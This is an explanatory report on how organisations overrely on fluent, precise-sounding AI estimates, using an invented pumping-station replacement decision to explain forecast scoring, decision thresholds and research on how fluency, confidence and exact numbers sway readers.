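# Overreliance on fluent AI estimates in organisational decisions

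## What an AI estimate is and how it enters a decision

An estimate is a number, range or probability for a quantity or event that is unknown when a decision is made, such as what a building will cost, how many customers will come or whether a machine will last another winter. Organisations have long bought estimates from engineers, surveyors and actuaries. They now also get them from AI systems, usually in clear, confident prose. Overreliance means giving such an estimate more weight than the evidence about its accuracy warrants. An organisation can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an AI estimate that deserved more weight than its own staff's guess.

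Many of the people who approve spending already use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use AI. The most common use is writing text with language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary prose. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a digest of the survey from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the share of firms doing this at 41%. More than two thirds of the executives use AI themselves in a typical week, though for only an hour and a half on average. These figures cover AI use of every kind, so they don't show how often an executive asks AI for a number and acts on it. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), half of the respondents said AI helps them make better decisions,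 but this is their own assessment.

### Where machine estimates come from

A manager who wants a number can type the question into a chat model, a language model that people use through conversation. The answer arrives in seconds and draws on the text the model learned from, whatever the manager pasted in, and sometimes a web search or a calculation. It may also include a measure of certainty that the manager didn't request. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting, found that models such as GPT-5.1 reply with a range when asked for the population of Montreal in 2027. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such certainty is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right. The paper accepts that a model's assessment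 of its own reliability can be informative on familiar kinds of question. But the manager usually has no record of how the model has done on questions like this one.

A forecasting system combines language models with search, data and fixed procedures to produce forecasts that somebody will later score. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes using one. The blogger asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it returned 7%, with a page of reasons and 212 sources. A rival company's system returned 8.8%. A human superforecaster, meaning a person with a record of unusually good forecasts, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

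Nobody can check these answers until 2040. The reason to take the 7% seriously is how well such systems have scored on elections, wars and other questions with known answers. In July 2026, the blogger judged from those scores that the best systems and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart clearly, with perhaps a very slight edge for the machines in finance and for the humans in everything else. The blogger was less sure that the scores carry over to very long-range or very strange questions, and I think most users would do well to share that doubt.

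The line between a chat model and a forecasting system is blurry. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats a bare model answering a single prompt as the simplest member of a family that includes systems that search, run code and revise their answers. It covers only predictions that can be scored, so it leaves out commentary about the future that nobody could mark right or wrong.

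The oldest kind of machine estimate is a statistical model's prediction, which needs no language model. An analyst takes the company's own records, such as the age, running hours and breakdowns of several hundred pumps, and fits a formula that relates breakdowns to age and running hours. The analyst can test the formula's accuracy on the company's own equipment by holding back some of the records, predicting them and measuring the errors. Such models are hard to beat at predicting from the kind of data they were fitted to. Xu and colleagues found only limited evidence that language models improve the extrapolation of a series of numbers. They report one experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting tools left accuracy unchanged or improved it, although a larger re-test found some benefit from the language model. But a fitted model takes no account of information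 outside its records, such as an email about a pump maker ending sales of spare parts, which a language model can read.

For this reason, people combine the two. Xu and colleagues describe a design in which a numerical model first forecasts air-ticket sales and a language model then revises the forecast using business context. They also list explanation among the main uses of language models in applied forecasting. A number from a fitted model can therefore appear in the same sort of paragraph as one that a chat model wrote from scratch.

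This report uses an invented example throughout. A manager at a water company asks a chat model what it would cost to replace an old pumping station and how likely the station is to fail next year. The model estimates a replacement cost of £4.37 million, with a 90% range of £4.1 to £4.8 million, and a 2% chance of failure. It includes a few well-written sentences about the age of the pumps and the maintenance history. A forecasting system with a strong record could have produced the same text, as could a report-writing tool attached to a model fitted to thirty years of the company's own breakdowns. The evidence behind the 2% would be very different in each case, but once somebody pastes the paragraph into a board paper, readers can't tell from the page which system produced it.

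### How to score an estimate

The pumping-station answer contains the three usual forms of estimate. The £4.37 million is a point estimate, a single figure. The £4.1 to £4.8 million is a range, and the 90% attached to it means about nine in ten such ranges should contain the true value. The 2% is a probability.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth, and it is easy to measure for a point estimate. Suppose a repair ends up costing £200,000. An estimate of "about £210,000" missed by £10,000, while an estimate of £187,350 missed by £12,650. The second estimate was more precise, meaning it was stated in finer detail, but less accurate.

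For ranges, the measure is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. Of twenty 90% ranges, eighteen should contain the final bill. If only thirteen do, coverage is 65% and the ranges are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found 65% coverage for ranges that small models, since superseded, had labelled 99%. The test used Fermi questions, which call for a rough order of magnitude, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Qin and Andriushchenko gave 11 newer models a different test, and the best reached 79.1% coverage against a target of 90%. Coverage should be read together with width, because a range from zero to infinity always contains the true value.

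A single probability is hard to score. If a model gives a station a 2% chance of failing next year, that estimate is compatible with the station failing or not failing. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, therefore recommends scoring probabilities in sets. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims in a set prove right. If a model gives each of 500 stations a 2% chance of failure and 10 fail, it is calibrated at that level. If 25 fail, the failure rate is 5% and the model's estimates were too low.

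Calibration alone is a weak virtue. Imagine 100 stations of which 10 will fail, and a model that gives every one of them a 10% chance. The model is perfectly calibrated and no help at all in choosing which station to replace. Now imagine one that gives 30% to a group of 20 stations, of which 6 fail, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 fail. It is just as well calibrated, and it also has discrimination: it gives higher probabilities to the things that happen. (For answers that are right or wrong, discrimination means higher confidence in the right ones.)

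Real forecasts can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones and still give inaccurate probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. It rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was under 20%. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones fairly well, but the high probabilities were far too high, and Brier proposed that the forecaster adjust his scale.

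The score that now bears Brier's name reflects both qualities. Take each probability p, subtract the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the result, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the example of the 100 stations, the flat 10% scores 0.090 and the forecasts that separate the two groups score 0.080. Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting probabilities they didn't believe, and squaring the errors has that effect. A forecaster who gives only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it scores 1, the worst possible, on each miss. Brier's own version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave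 figures twice as large as today's.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. *Forecast verification* notes that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good score without any skill. If 2 stations in 100 fail, a person who answers 0% for all of them gets a Brier score of 0.02, which looks very good, despite missing both failures. This matters for the pumping station because the event is rare.

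### When an estimate changes a decision

A forecast can be highly accurate and still be of little use, like a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. It is useful only if it changes what somebody does, and in a yes-or-no decision it can do that only by moving the decision-maker's estimate across the threshold for acting.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives the threshold from a simple model that meteorologists have used since the early twentieth century. Protecting against an event costs C, whether or not the event happens. Going unprotected costs L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, going unprotected costs p × L on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

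The ratio C/L varies a good deal between users. The published values that Richardson collects include 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At a 10% chance of frost, an orchard owner should therefore protect the trees, but a road authority should not grit the roads.

For the water company, replacing the station a year early costs an extra £1 million and a failure would cost £40 million, so early replacement is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 1/40, or 2.5%. At the estimated 2%, waiting costs £0.8 million on average, which is £200,000 less than acting, so the estimate, taken at face value, supports waiting. At 3%, waiting would cost £1.2 million on average, and the company should replace the station now. Revising the estimate from 2% to 0.1% would therefore not change the decision, but revising it to 3% would reverse it. Similarly, whether the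 replacement costs £4.37 million or £4.6 million matters to the decision only if some limit, such as a budget ceiling, lies between the two.

The margin is thin, because among 200 stations like this one, a 2% chance means four failures a year and a 2.5% chance means five. Richardson's rule assumes calibrated probabilities, and he recommends correcting uncalibrated ones before users act on them. If events that this chat model gives a 2% chance happen 4% of the time, the company should replace the station. Discrimination also matters, because a model that gives every old station a 2% chance adds no information about this one.

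The rule also assumes that the company cares only about its average loss and can put a monetary value on every consequence. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows how much the first assumption can matter. He modelled a month of daily warnings about a hazard with a one-in-thirty chance each day, where protection cost a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when the system raised false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, but extreme losses were lowest when it raised them on 23%. A company that could not survive a £40 million bill would have good reason to act at a probability below 2.5%, and so would one whose failed station might flood homes. The station example assumes that the company can absorb the loss and that early replacement removes the risk for the year.

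That company is about to wait because a figure is half a percentage point below the line. Whether it should depends on three questions. How much can a reader infer about whether the figures are right from the fluent sentences, the two decimal places and the tidy range? What kind of checking, and how much, does the answer need before £40 million depends on it? And how much of the research on when to believe human forecasters also applies to a machine?

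## Does a well-written answer deserve more belief?

The chat model's answer about the pumping station is easy to read. Psychologists use the term fluency for how easily people can read and understand a text, whether or not it is true. Schwarz et al. (2020) distinguish how easily people can see the words, which depends on things like print and contrast, from how easily they can understand them. A professional report is usually easy to read in both ways.

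Fluency is different from clarity, detail and length. "The station is in fair condition for its age and should continue to give good service" is fluent but unclear, because it gives no idea how likely a failure is. "Pump 2 bearing 91°C, limit 85°C" is clear and detailed but not fluent, and a finance director may have to read it twice. Clarity and detail help a reader check an estimate, because a definite claim can be shown to be wrong and each detail can be looked up. Fluency and length alone don't, but experiments have found that both can make people more inclined to believe an answer.

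### Ease of reading and judged truth

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, in which 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more legible ones significantly more often than chance.

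The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the judgements vary). Repetition has a larger effect. People rate a trivia statement as truer if they have seen it before, probably in part because a familiar statement is easier to process. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled the experiments on repetition and found an effect of 0.49 standard deviations.

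Coloured letters have little in common with business prose. An essay by Norbert Schwarz for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes a closer case, in which Matthew McGlone and his colleagues found that people were more likely to believe a statement that rhymed than one with the same meaning that didn't. Still, the students had nothing at stake, and for the obscure cities they had little else to go on. A director who has run pumping stations for twenty years should rely less on ease of reading than the students did, though a director who has never seen one is closer to their position.

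*Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that ease affects belief because people have learned from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. In one of its experiments, participants trusted easy statements less after a training phase in which such statements tended to be false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found this lesson harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. So people can unlearn the habit if they get feedback. Participants in these experiments got it within one session, but a board may wait years to find out whether a 2% estimate was right.

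### Polish as a costly signal

If people learned to trust polished writing, it may once have deserved some trust. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal is informative when good candidates can send it more cheaply than bad ones. Applied to prose, the argument that AI has broken this signal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers treat polish as a sign of careful work.
2. Among human authors, polish took effort and skill, so it carried some information about the work behind it.
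3. Language models make polish nearly free.
4. Therefore, polish no longer separates careful work from careless work.

A hypothetical example shows how polish could stop being a sign of care. Suppose a board receives 100 careful estimates and 100 careless ones. In the past, 80 of the careful estimates and 40 of the careless ones were polished, so a polished estimate had an 80 in 120 chance, or 67%, of being careful. Once a language model writes up every estimate, 98 in each group are polished, and the chance falls to 50%, the same as for an estimate picked at random.

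The experiments on colour and rhyme support the first premise only indirectly, because they measured belief in single statements. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. They gave 81 people short academic summaries, some accurate and some containing fluent inventions such as a fictional Chinese dynasty. Judging from the text alone, participants rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 out of 10 for truth and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference well within chance. One participant called the texts "believable and well written". But the fabricated texts in this comparison were about silk and matcha and the accurate one was about quantum computing, so the topics may have affected the ratings, and I would treat the result as weak evidence.

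The best evidence on the other two premises comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply with a bid and a short written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. Five criteria measured tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the post and understood the task. The four generic criteria were relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone.

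Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $150. Employers had good reason to favour higher-scoring proposals, because applicants who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

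However, employers were paying for tailoring. When Galdin and Silbert scored the two groups of criteria separately, the generic ones earned no statistically significant premium. The generic score mixed grammar and tone with skills and experience, so it isn't a pure measure of polish. Even so, the second premise seems to need correcting, because the informative part of a good proposal was the evidence that its author had thought about this particular job.

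Language models also made proposals easier to write. In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the applicant's profile with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.88 points on average, against 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took more time tended to score lower. By the spring and summer of 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in score was worth only $14.85 to employers, and the score no longer predicted whether the person hired would do the job well.

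Galdin and Silbert also used a model fitted to the market before ChatGPT to simulate hiring if written proposals carried no information at all. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which used data from the same platform, found that employers in practice gave more weight to applicants' past work. It found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. The two results are compatible, since a market can fill as many jobs as before with less able people.

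In the water company's case, the tailored part of the answer is the sentences about the pumps' age and maintenance history. An engineer would once have had to open the file to write them. A chat model can write them from two lines that the manager pasted into the question, so they are weak evidence that a person or a model has worked through the maintenance records.

### Does cheap polish always mislead?

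The link between writing and quality has changed more sharply in research papers than in job applications. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Among papers posted since 2023 without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to have reached a journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were less likely to have done so. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

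Kusumegi and colleagues' main measure gives higher scores to long sentences and long words, so it captures sophistication, not ease of reading. Complex prose is often less fluent, so the finding bears on the wider idea that impressive writing signals good work. They also caution that they have not shown cause and effect. They used software to infer AI use from abstracts, which probably missed authors who edited the output heavily, and the papers predate today's models. In practice, a reader also needs to know whether AI helped before deciding if an impressive sentence is a good or bad sign, and a board paper often won't disclose this.

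Nor does the conclusion follow automatically from cheap polish. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, set out a simple model of a person writing a pitch:

pitch quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

Readers want to judge a writer's expertise, but they see only the quality of the pitch, which combines that expertise with the boost from AI. They could still rank writers if AI improved every pitch by the same amount, but the boost varies from person to person in ways they can't see, which adds noise. Readers make more mistakes if the boost is larger for novices, because that also narrows the gap between novices and experts, and fewer if it is much larger for experts, because the gap widens.

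In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT makes it harder to tell experts from novices, using 343 writers and 801 evaluators. Each writer produced pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. Evaluators with experience of hiring or investing in the field then judged whether each writer was an expert. They made 4 to 9% more errors on average when writers had access to ChatGPT. But among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and the evaluators' judgments became more accurate.

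An increase of 4 to 9% is well short of a collapse. It also suggests that the value of polish as a sign of quality depends on how an organisation uses language models. A polished memo may still be a good sign if engineers use a model to write up calculations they have already done while everyone else's memos stay rough, but not if anyone can get an equally polished memo by typing a question.

A related objection is that better models also write better. This is surely true over the long run, since early language models wrote clumsily and knew less, so a clumsy answer was a fair warning. But a manager rarely has to choose between an early model and a current one. Managers usually need to know whether a particular answer from a particular model is right. A current model writes its good and bad answers in much the same smooth prose, so the quality of the writing is almost no help in judging the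 2%.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

Even if style is uninformative, the reasons in an answer might help readers spot mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, most with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o-mini answered short trivia questions.

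The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model computed for its own answer. Participants never saw this probability. The researchers chose questions on which it ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time.

One of the two gaps, the calibration gap, is the difference between how well the model's internal confidence matched its accuracy and how well people's confidence in its answers did. People did much worse, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they trusted the models too much. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their confidence was out by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

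The discrimination gap concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured it with a score called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin flip would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people reading its usual explanation |
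| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal numbers held useful information about which answers were wrong, and very little of it reached the people reading the prose.

A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34. The barest version gave only the answer and a phrase indicating confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for this was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the barest answers, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. So if the chat model had added three more paragraphs about the pumping station, the manager would probably have been more confident in the 2% figure but no more likely to notice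 an error.

The researchers then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases in which "I am not sure" went with low confidence and "I am sure" with high confidence. Both gaps narrowed. Yet on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, those answers were no more accurate than before. People could see which of the model's answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to replace them. A manager who learns that the 2% is doubtful is in a similar position, but can ask an engineer.

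All three models are old, and newer ones would get far more of these questions right. Higher accuracy alone would shrink the calibration gap, because 95% confidence is justified in a model that is right 95% of the time, but it would not by itself help people find the one wrong answer in twenty. The AUC of about 0.59 was also measured on explanations that these three models wrote. A newer model's explanations might make its errors easier or harder to spot, so the exact figure may not apply to a 2026 system.

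Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied which features of an answer help people rely on it appropriately. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. They then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so they could control whether each answer was correct and whether it included an explanation or clickable sources.

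Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. This makes sense, because a model usually gives reasons for whatever answer it has produced. Sources worked better because they increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. If the chat model's paragraph said the pumps were installed in 1988 and later called them twenty years old, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Finding no contradiction would be much weaker evidence that the paragraph was right, since a consistent account can still be false.

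Kim and colleagues found that simply including sources made people more confident, and they cite earlier work in which users rarely clicked on the links and the links often failed to support the text. Seeing the evidence may not be enough either. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people original texts beside AI translations, some written for easy reading and others closer to the original. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher, so they were not just rewarding readability. For complex literary and philosophical prose, their ratings showed no reliable difference. Similarly, attaching a maintenance log to the station estimate would help an engineer more than a board member who can't interpret it.

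### Discounting AI text and slowing readers down

Some readers already correct for this by trusting text less when they are told that AI wrote it. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which labelling news headlines "AI-generated" lowered belief in them, even when they were true or written by people, although a study of health content found no significant overall effect. In hiring, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

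Trusting all AI estimates less doesn't solve the problem, though. It lowers belief in the chat model's guess and in a forecast from a system with an excellent record by much the same amount, so the reader is no better at telling them apart. It could even make decisions worse by leading a board to prefer a weaker estimate from its own staff. It also doesn't help once somebody has pasted the paragraph into a board paper without the label saying it came from AI.

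Another idea is to make text harder to read so that people slow down and think, but Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) found that this had no effect on how many trick questions people solved. Their paper, *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled a well-known experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. In the original experiment, students had solved more questions when they appeared in a faint, awkward font.

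Asking the chat model for plainer or uglier prose therefore helps little, and there is no good reason to trust an engineer's estimate less because it arrived in a badly punctuated email. It is more useful to ask both the model and the engineer for the failure records behind the number, in a form that somebody at the company knows how to interpret.

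## How people read stated confidence and exact numbers

The chat model's smoothly written answer about the pumping station also shows signs of certainty. It gives the cost to the nearest £10,000, with a 90% range, and the chance of failure as a flat 2%. The range and the 2% are forms of stated confidence, the certainty an adviser expresses in words, as a percentage or through the width of a range. The extra digits in the cost only add precision, but readers tend to take them as a sign of confidence too.

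### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People often can't see what an adviser knows, so they go by how sure the adviser sounds. The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone call this the confidence heuristic, the habit of assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. They tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) with three experiments in which students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other made the same calls with about 15 percentage points more confidence, so a 65% chance became 80%. Both were right about the same number of stocks, yet two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's press release on the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial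 advisors* (2001).

The preference is odd, because the students could see how the stocks had done. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) discusses one explanation, that the students judged the advisers one stock at a time. The advisers called 18 of the 24 stocks correctly. If, for simplicity, the calibrated adviser had said 75% every time and the overconfident one 90%, the overconfident adviser would have been closer to the truth on the 18 correct calls but much further away on the six wrong ones, and would have had the worse Brier score, 0.21 against 0.19. But a student who looked at each stock separately would have seen the overconfident adviser do better on three-quarters of them.

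A conspicuous mistake can reverse people's preference for confident sources. Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues showed this with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes their experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt, but less credible when the witness had made an error about the time a thief left the victim's room. In a second experiment, 103 people compared a confident and an uncertain witness to a car accident. They believed the confident one until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they favoured the uncertain one.

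MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a particular person's confidence matches their accuracy. This is a fairly sensible habit, but it protects people only if they get that evidence.

Sah and her colleagues tested how an adviser's confidence affects credibility when people can see whether the advice was right. In their first experiment, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, with help from an adviser who was on average either 95% or 30% confident. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each guess. Participants rated inaccurate advisers as less credible if they had been confident (2.23 on a five-point scale) than if they had been unsure (2.84). They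 rated accurate advisers as slightly more credible if they had been confident.

The second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser had been right. Sah and colleagues measured influence by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Among participants who got no feedback, the weight was 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for unsure ones, and the advisers' accuracy made no difference.

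These participants were more cautious in their ratings than in their behaviour. They rated a confident adviser of unknown accuracy at 3.54, compared with the 4.41 that others gave a confident adviser whose accuracy they had seen, but the two advisers had about equal influence. A board member may likewise say that an AI estimate should be treated with caution and then budget for exactly that figure.

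Other participants could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser sounded unsure, and 0.63 times when the adviser sounded confident. The experimenters had made confidence independent of accuracy, so confident advisers who were wrong got less scrutiny than they deserved. The participants had no reason to suspect this, and checking doubtful advisers first makes sense if confidence goes with accuracy.

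The water company's situation is close to the condition without feedback, because a single year can't show whether 2% was right. The company will find out what a replacement costs only after it has spent the money.

### Why exact numbers persuade

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, use the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to explain why exact figures influence people. Grice held that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to say what is true and relevant, and to give as much detail as the listener needs but no more. Listeners therefore assume that extra detail has a purpose. Suppose one fan reports that a marathon winner finished in 2 hours 48 minutes, and another reports 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. In a pilot study with 45 people, 82% thought the second report was more likely to mean a close finish, since nobody would bother with split seconds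 if the winner had led by minutes.

An engineer who says "£4.37 million" instead of "about £4 million" seems to have grounds for the extra precision. This inference has some basis when people talk to each other. Zhang and Schwarz cite research showing that speakers tend to choose finer-grained expressions when they are more confident in what they say.

The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people take exact numbers as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes both. In the first, participants read other people's answers to geography questions, some as exact as 20.85 miles and others rounded to 21 miles, and judged the people with the more exact answers to be more confident. In the second, players in a game guessed prices using suggestions from an audience, and clearly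 preferred advisers who offered figures like $63 to those who offered figures like $60.

In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Loschelder (2020) tested whether advice steadily gains influence as it becomes more precise, or whether too many digits backfire by making the adviser look foolish. The results, from 195 participants, favoured the steady increase, although the relationship was not strong. People who thought the advice was better also followed it more, which fits the idea that they read precision as a sign of quality. But the experiment varied only precision, so it doesn't prove that perceived quality caused people to follow the advice.

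A rival explanation doesn't depend on the speaker. A precise figure may lead people to think on a finer scale and so adjust away from it in smaller steps. Zhang and Schwarz tested the two accounts by changing the source of a number but not its digits. They told 112 people the shop price of a DVD drive, either $29.75 or $30, and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, participants estimated the retailer's cost at $4.70 below the exact price but $8.20 below the round one. When the price was supposedly a computer program's average across several shops, the gaps were $8.10 and $7.60, which was not a reliable difference. The digits were the same in both cases, so a finer mental scale can't be the whole explanation.

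Precision also loses its influence when the detail is irrelevant to the estimate. Other participants learned that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy had made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. Seeing 50.2% instead of 50% raised their estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41% to 47.3%, but had no reliable effect on estimates for the player ranked 108th. Zhang and Schwarz also report earlier findings that precise figures have no extra influence when the speaker seems untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent in the subject.

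It is hard to say whether people read a chat model's exact figures as calculated output or as a speaker's choice. The program in the experiment fetched prices and averaged them, so its decimals came from arithmetic. A chat model answers in sentences, and a manager may well treat it as a speaker who chose to say 4.37. The distinction matters less once the manager pastes the figure into a board paper, because the paper has a human author whom the board presumably trusts, and the directors will reasonably assume that the author had a reason for the second decimal place.

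The rest of the answer gives them grounds to doubt it. The 90% range, £4.1 million to £4.8 million, is £700,000 wide, 70 times the £10,000 step implied by the last digit. If the range reflects the real uncertainty, "about £4.4 million" would have given the board almost as much information.

Exact digits can also come from a calculation with rough inputs. A building of 1,150 square metres at £3,800 per square metre costs exactly £4.37 million, even if somebody guessed both numbers. If the true floor area is 10% larger, that total is £437,000 too low. Some exact figures are justified, such as the sum of signed quotations from suppliers, so it is a mistake to dismiss them all as false precision. The board therefore needs to ask for the calculation behind the figure, because the number of digits doesn't show how the model or the manager got there.

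### Advice that admits uncertainty

Price and Stone's experiments don't show that people prefer certainty in itself, because both of their advisers gave probabilities. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this directly in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, stated a numerical probability or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When participants chose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that participants disliked it when advisers who seemed confident added a "probably".

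These results are compatible with the confidence heuristic if people distinguish doubt about an event from doubt about the adviser. For example, a forecaster sounds competent when she gives a 70% chance of rain but may sound uninformed if she says "I'm not sure".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, tested whether people act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted things like the scores of upcoming games or the number of deaths from COVID-19, then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a range around it. The adviser was a statistical model in ten of the studies, so the results are more relevant to machine estimates than most research on advice is.

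In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though in several of these the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was small. In the sports studies, a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's prediction over their own. Most of them stuck with their own prediction either way, even though the advice was better in nearly all the studies. A range can therefore lead some people to follow good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

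Adding a range can also make people more likely to follow bad advice. In one study, the adviser's baseball predictions were random, and participants would have done better to ignore them. They still followed the adviser on 35.4% of predictions when a range was included, compared with 31.1% when it wasn't.

Part of the effect seems to come from people checking their own guess against the range. In the COVID-19 study, participants whose first guess lay outside the range gave the model's advice a weight of 0.56 if they saw the range and 0.49 if they didn't. Those whose first guess lay inside it changed their estimate less if they saw the range than if they didn't, presumably because it reassured them. A range of £4.1 to £4.8 million is likely to change the mind of a finance director who expects the new station to cost £3 million, which is useful if the range is sound but harmful if it isn't.

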